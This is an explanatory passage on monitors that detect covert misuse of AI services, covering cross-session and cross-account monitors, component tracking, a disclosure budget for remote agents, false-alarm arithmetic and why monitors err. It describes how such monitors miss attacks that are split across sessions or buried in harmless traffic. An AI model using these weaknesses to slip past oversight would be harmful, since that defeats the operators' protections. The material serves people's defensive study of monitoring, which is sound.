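In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) used a program to score each prompt in a user's history of up to 400 for harmfulness, and kept the 30 highest-scoring prompts. A language model then read those prompts and decided whether the user was harmful. They report AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Llama-3-70B, AUC rose from 0.71 when judging single prompts to 0.86 when judging users. With a smaller model they had trained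 for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

La Malfa and colleagues' theorem about fixed windows applies to monitors that keep only the most recent prompts. A buffer that keeps the most suspicious prompts can include some from any point in the history, but it can still drop a prompt that matters only in combination with others, because the first program scores each prompt separately.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, avoid this kind of ranking. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads only the main model's outputs and marks each component 1 if the session produced it and 0 if not. Suppose a list has six components, and a user's two sessions give (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0). Combining them with a logical OR gives (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), so the user has three of the six. The monitor flags the user when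 the fraction reaches a chosen level. Harmless sessions add nothing, and a component stays in the record once the user has it. The tracker therefore needs only one bit per component, but the language model that sets the bits can get them wrong.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that scores each request for suspicion, then groups it with similar requests from any account. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has collected enough suspicious requests, a second language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one. The researchers hid cybersecurity tasks among ordinary conversations with AI agents, with ten or a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one.

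*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, including 583 harmless ones for the harmful-assembly test. One monitor read only the agent's current message, and another read the whole conversation so far.

| Study | What the monitor judges together | Detection when judged separately | Detection when judged together | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
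| *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* | One whole conversation | 78% | 96% | At most 10% for both |
| Isak and Dressman | All of one user's sessions | 45% | 75% | About 1.8% separately, 3.6% together |
| Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | Similar requests from many accounts, with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one | 55% | 66% | 1.5% for both |

Isak and Dressman report precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Their false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from it, assuming that half of their 336 scenarios were harmful. The rows are not directly comparable because the rates measure different things. In the study across accounts, the rates are the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

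All three rows show a gain from reading requests together, but the gain depends on how much unrelated material is mixed in. With only ten harmless conversations per harmful one, the monitor that read across accounts detected at least 81% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 2.35%, while the monitor that judged conversations separately detected 75% at 2.72%. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues conclude that this advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

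Giving a monitor the whole record does not always improve detection. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared a monitor that judged each session separately with one that read every message from all the sessions in a single pass. Both monitors' detection rates fell by about half on a set of scenarios where the attack was visible only across sessions. The whole record was well within the amount of text the model could read at once, so truncation did not cause the missed detections. A third monitor, which gave the same model only the 50 highest-ranked fragments, detected the most attacks in both of the test's scenario sets. The test was small, with 54 scenarios per set, and used models from one company and prompts that Azarafrooz had not tried to improve.

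Detecting misuse is also easier than detecting it at the right moment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* marks a window in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first harmful commitment until it carries out the harmful goal. The monitor that read whole conversations raised its first alarm inside this window in only 17% of harmful transcripts, and the one that read single messages did so in 33%. The best design, in which one model picks out relevant quotations and another scores them, reached 50%. Most mistimed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An online monitor that stops a conversation there interrupts work that might have turned out harmless.

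Rereading the history before each decision takes a lot of computation. In a conversation of 100 messages of equal length, a monitor that reads everything so far at each message reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages, about fifty times as many as one that reads each message once. The first monitor can reduce this work by reusing its earlier calculations. The buffer needs one additional model call per query. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues compare each request only with a summary of each cluster and seldom call the second model, so about 99% of requests have almost no additional delay.

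### A disclosure budget

An operator can also limit how much a user learns in total. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a limit for AI agents, where the AI model is in the position of the database user and must not learn too much. A company wants a powerful model on a remote server to plan work on its private files without seeing them. A program on the company's own computer therefore describes each file to the model using a few fixed fields, such as its type, role and age.

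A local gatekeeper keeps a counter B(o) for each object o, such as a file. Each field f has a weight w_f, which is higher if the field does more to identify the object. The cost Δₜ(o) of turn t is the sum of the weights of the fields that the model sees for the first time in that turn. After T turns, the counter is

B(o) = Δ₁(o) + Δ₂(o) + … + Δ_T(o),

and the gatekeeper permits the next disclosure only if

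B(o) + Δ_{T+1}(o) ≤ τ(o),

where τ(o) is a threshold that can depend on how sensitive the object is.

Revealing an object's type or age adds 0.5 each to the counter, its sensitivity level adds 1 and its role adds 2. Each tag for the object's contents adds 1, each tag for a possible use adds 0.5, and each link to another object adds 3. If the remote model has received a document's type, age, sensitivity and role, three tags for its contents and two for its uses, the counter is at 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 8. With a threshold of 10, the gatekeeper refuses to reveal a link to another file, because that would bring the counter to 11. It can repeat the earlier fields without raising the counter, just as Audit Expert can answer a query for a total that can be derived from earlier ones.

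Yu and colleagues describe the budget as "a concrete local rule", not a full information-theoretic guarantee. Its weights are their own estimates of how identifying each field is, whereas a differential privacy budget adds up proven limits. Adding up weights also ignores combinations, so two low-weight fields might together single out one file, just as two harmless totals gave away Dodd's salary. Refusals can leak information too. If the amount deducted from the budget depends on how many tags the file has, the remote model can infer from a refusal that there are many.

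In 60 test tasks, no password, name or other sensitive item reached the remote model. This protection came from the fixed fields, which have no place for a password, and not from the budget. With one planning model, plan quality was 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 when the model was given everything.

A budget also has to take effect early. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) measured how many protected values an observer learned from groups of communicating AI agents over as many as 20 turns. About 62% of first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns, and later turns added little. A limit that took effect only near the twentieth turn would have prevented few disclosures.

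A budget for dangerous knowledge would be harder to define, because a chat model's answers aren't divided into fields with preassigned weights. Somebody would have to estimate how much each answer helps an attacker, a judgement other monitors also have to make.

### When misuse is rare

Even an accurate monitor flags mostly innocent people if very few users do harm. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 100 of whom are assembling something harmful. A monitor detects 90% of harmful users and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the others:

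| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling something harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Innocent | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |

Only 90 of about 10,090 flagged users, or 0.9%, are doing anything harmful. An alarm is strong evidence, since it is 900 times as likely for a harmful user as for an innocent one. But the odds that a given user was harmful were about 1 to 100,000 before the alarm, so they are still about 1 to 111 after it. Blocking every flagged user would block about 111 innocent people for each harmful one.

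An alarm is therefore more useful for choosing whom to examine further. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flagged user, the whole list takes about 1,700 hours. A second check that also detects 90% of harmful users and wrongly confirms 1% of innocent ones would leave 81 harmful users and about 100 innocent ones, as long as its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. They may not be, because harmless questions that mislead one language model may well mislead another.

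The false-alarm rates in the studies are far above 0.1%. At Isak and Dressman's rate of 3.6%, the monitor would flag about 360,000 innocent users to find 75 harmful ones. Their monitor's precision was about 95% on a test with balanced harmful and harmless cases, but it would fall to about 0.02% with so few harmful users.

For half of all alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 9 in a million. Current tests are too small to confirm a rate that low. A monitor that raised no false alarms on 583 harmless transcripts could still have a true rate of 0.5%, since a monitor with that rate has about a 5% chance of such a result. At 0.5%, it would flag 50,000 of every 10 million innocent users.

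It also matters whether a false-alarm rate is measured per user or per request. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless requests, independently each time, someone who sends 50 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one, and someone who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a study of detecting attempts to copy a model through its answers, notes that per-query rates may understate the risk for heavy users. It therefore simulated 500 harmless sessions of 50 queries each, and at one setting its detector raised a false alarm in 1.3% of them.

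### What a monitor assumes and why it errs

A monitor can work only if the operator can read users' requests and keep some record of them. If someone runs a model on their own computer, there may be no operator to do so.

The operator also has to know which requests belong together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assume that a provider can trace all of a person's queries to that person, even across sessions, and Isak and Dressman combine sessions under one user ID. If a whole company shares an account, the monitor may attribute to one person components that ten employees obtained for unrelated reasons. Grouping similar requests across accounts does not require a shared user ID, but it may group requests from strangers who have the same job.

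Some errors come from computation. A monitor may keep only part of the history to save time, or a language model may miss a connection in a long one, as in Azarafrooz's test. Better models and more computing power should reduce these errors, which have little to do with the coNP-completeness of auditing counts. Isak and Dressman's method, for example, combines sessions with a simple logical OR, which is easy to compute.

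Other detection errors come from missing context. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) gives the example of copying an image, which is harmless in a backup and harmful if the purpose is to steal it secretly. Monitors usually judged such actions more accurately when they could also read the agent's reasoning. More computing power does not help if the record contains no clue to the purpose.

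A third source of error is that harm has no clear definition. Two AI models marked where an agent first did something harmful in 40 transcripts from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, and they chose the same message in only 67.5% of them. Most of the monitors that judge an agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused the first harmful request. The benchmark counts these as false alarms because the agent did no harm, but an operator looking for dangerous users might want to see them.

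The other studies had to set their own criteria. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues labelled prompts harmful if they came from questions that safety-trained models refused to answer. Isak and Dressman counted an attack as successful once it had produced half of its components, and they acknowledge that the 50% threshold is a convention. OpenAI says in its account of GPT-5's training that a yes-or-no rule for refusals works poorly for biology and cybersecurity, because a general answer to a question may be safe while a detailed one helps an attacker.

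Azarafrooz makes the definition precise by giving each simulated agent a written policy and counting anything that breaks it as a violation. A customer-service agent, for example, may discuss orders and accounts but must not share credentials or run code. The benchmark also counts false alarms separately for harmless activity that resembles an attack and for plainly harmless activity. A policy like this is easy to write for an agent with one narrow job. But a general-purpose chatbot serves chemistry students, nurses and security engineers, and a rule strict enough to stop harmful assembly in their fields may also stop their ordinary work.
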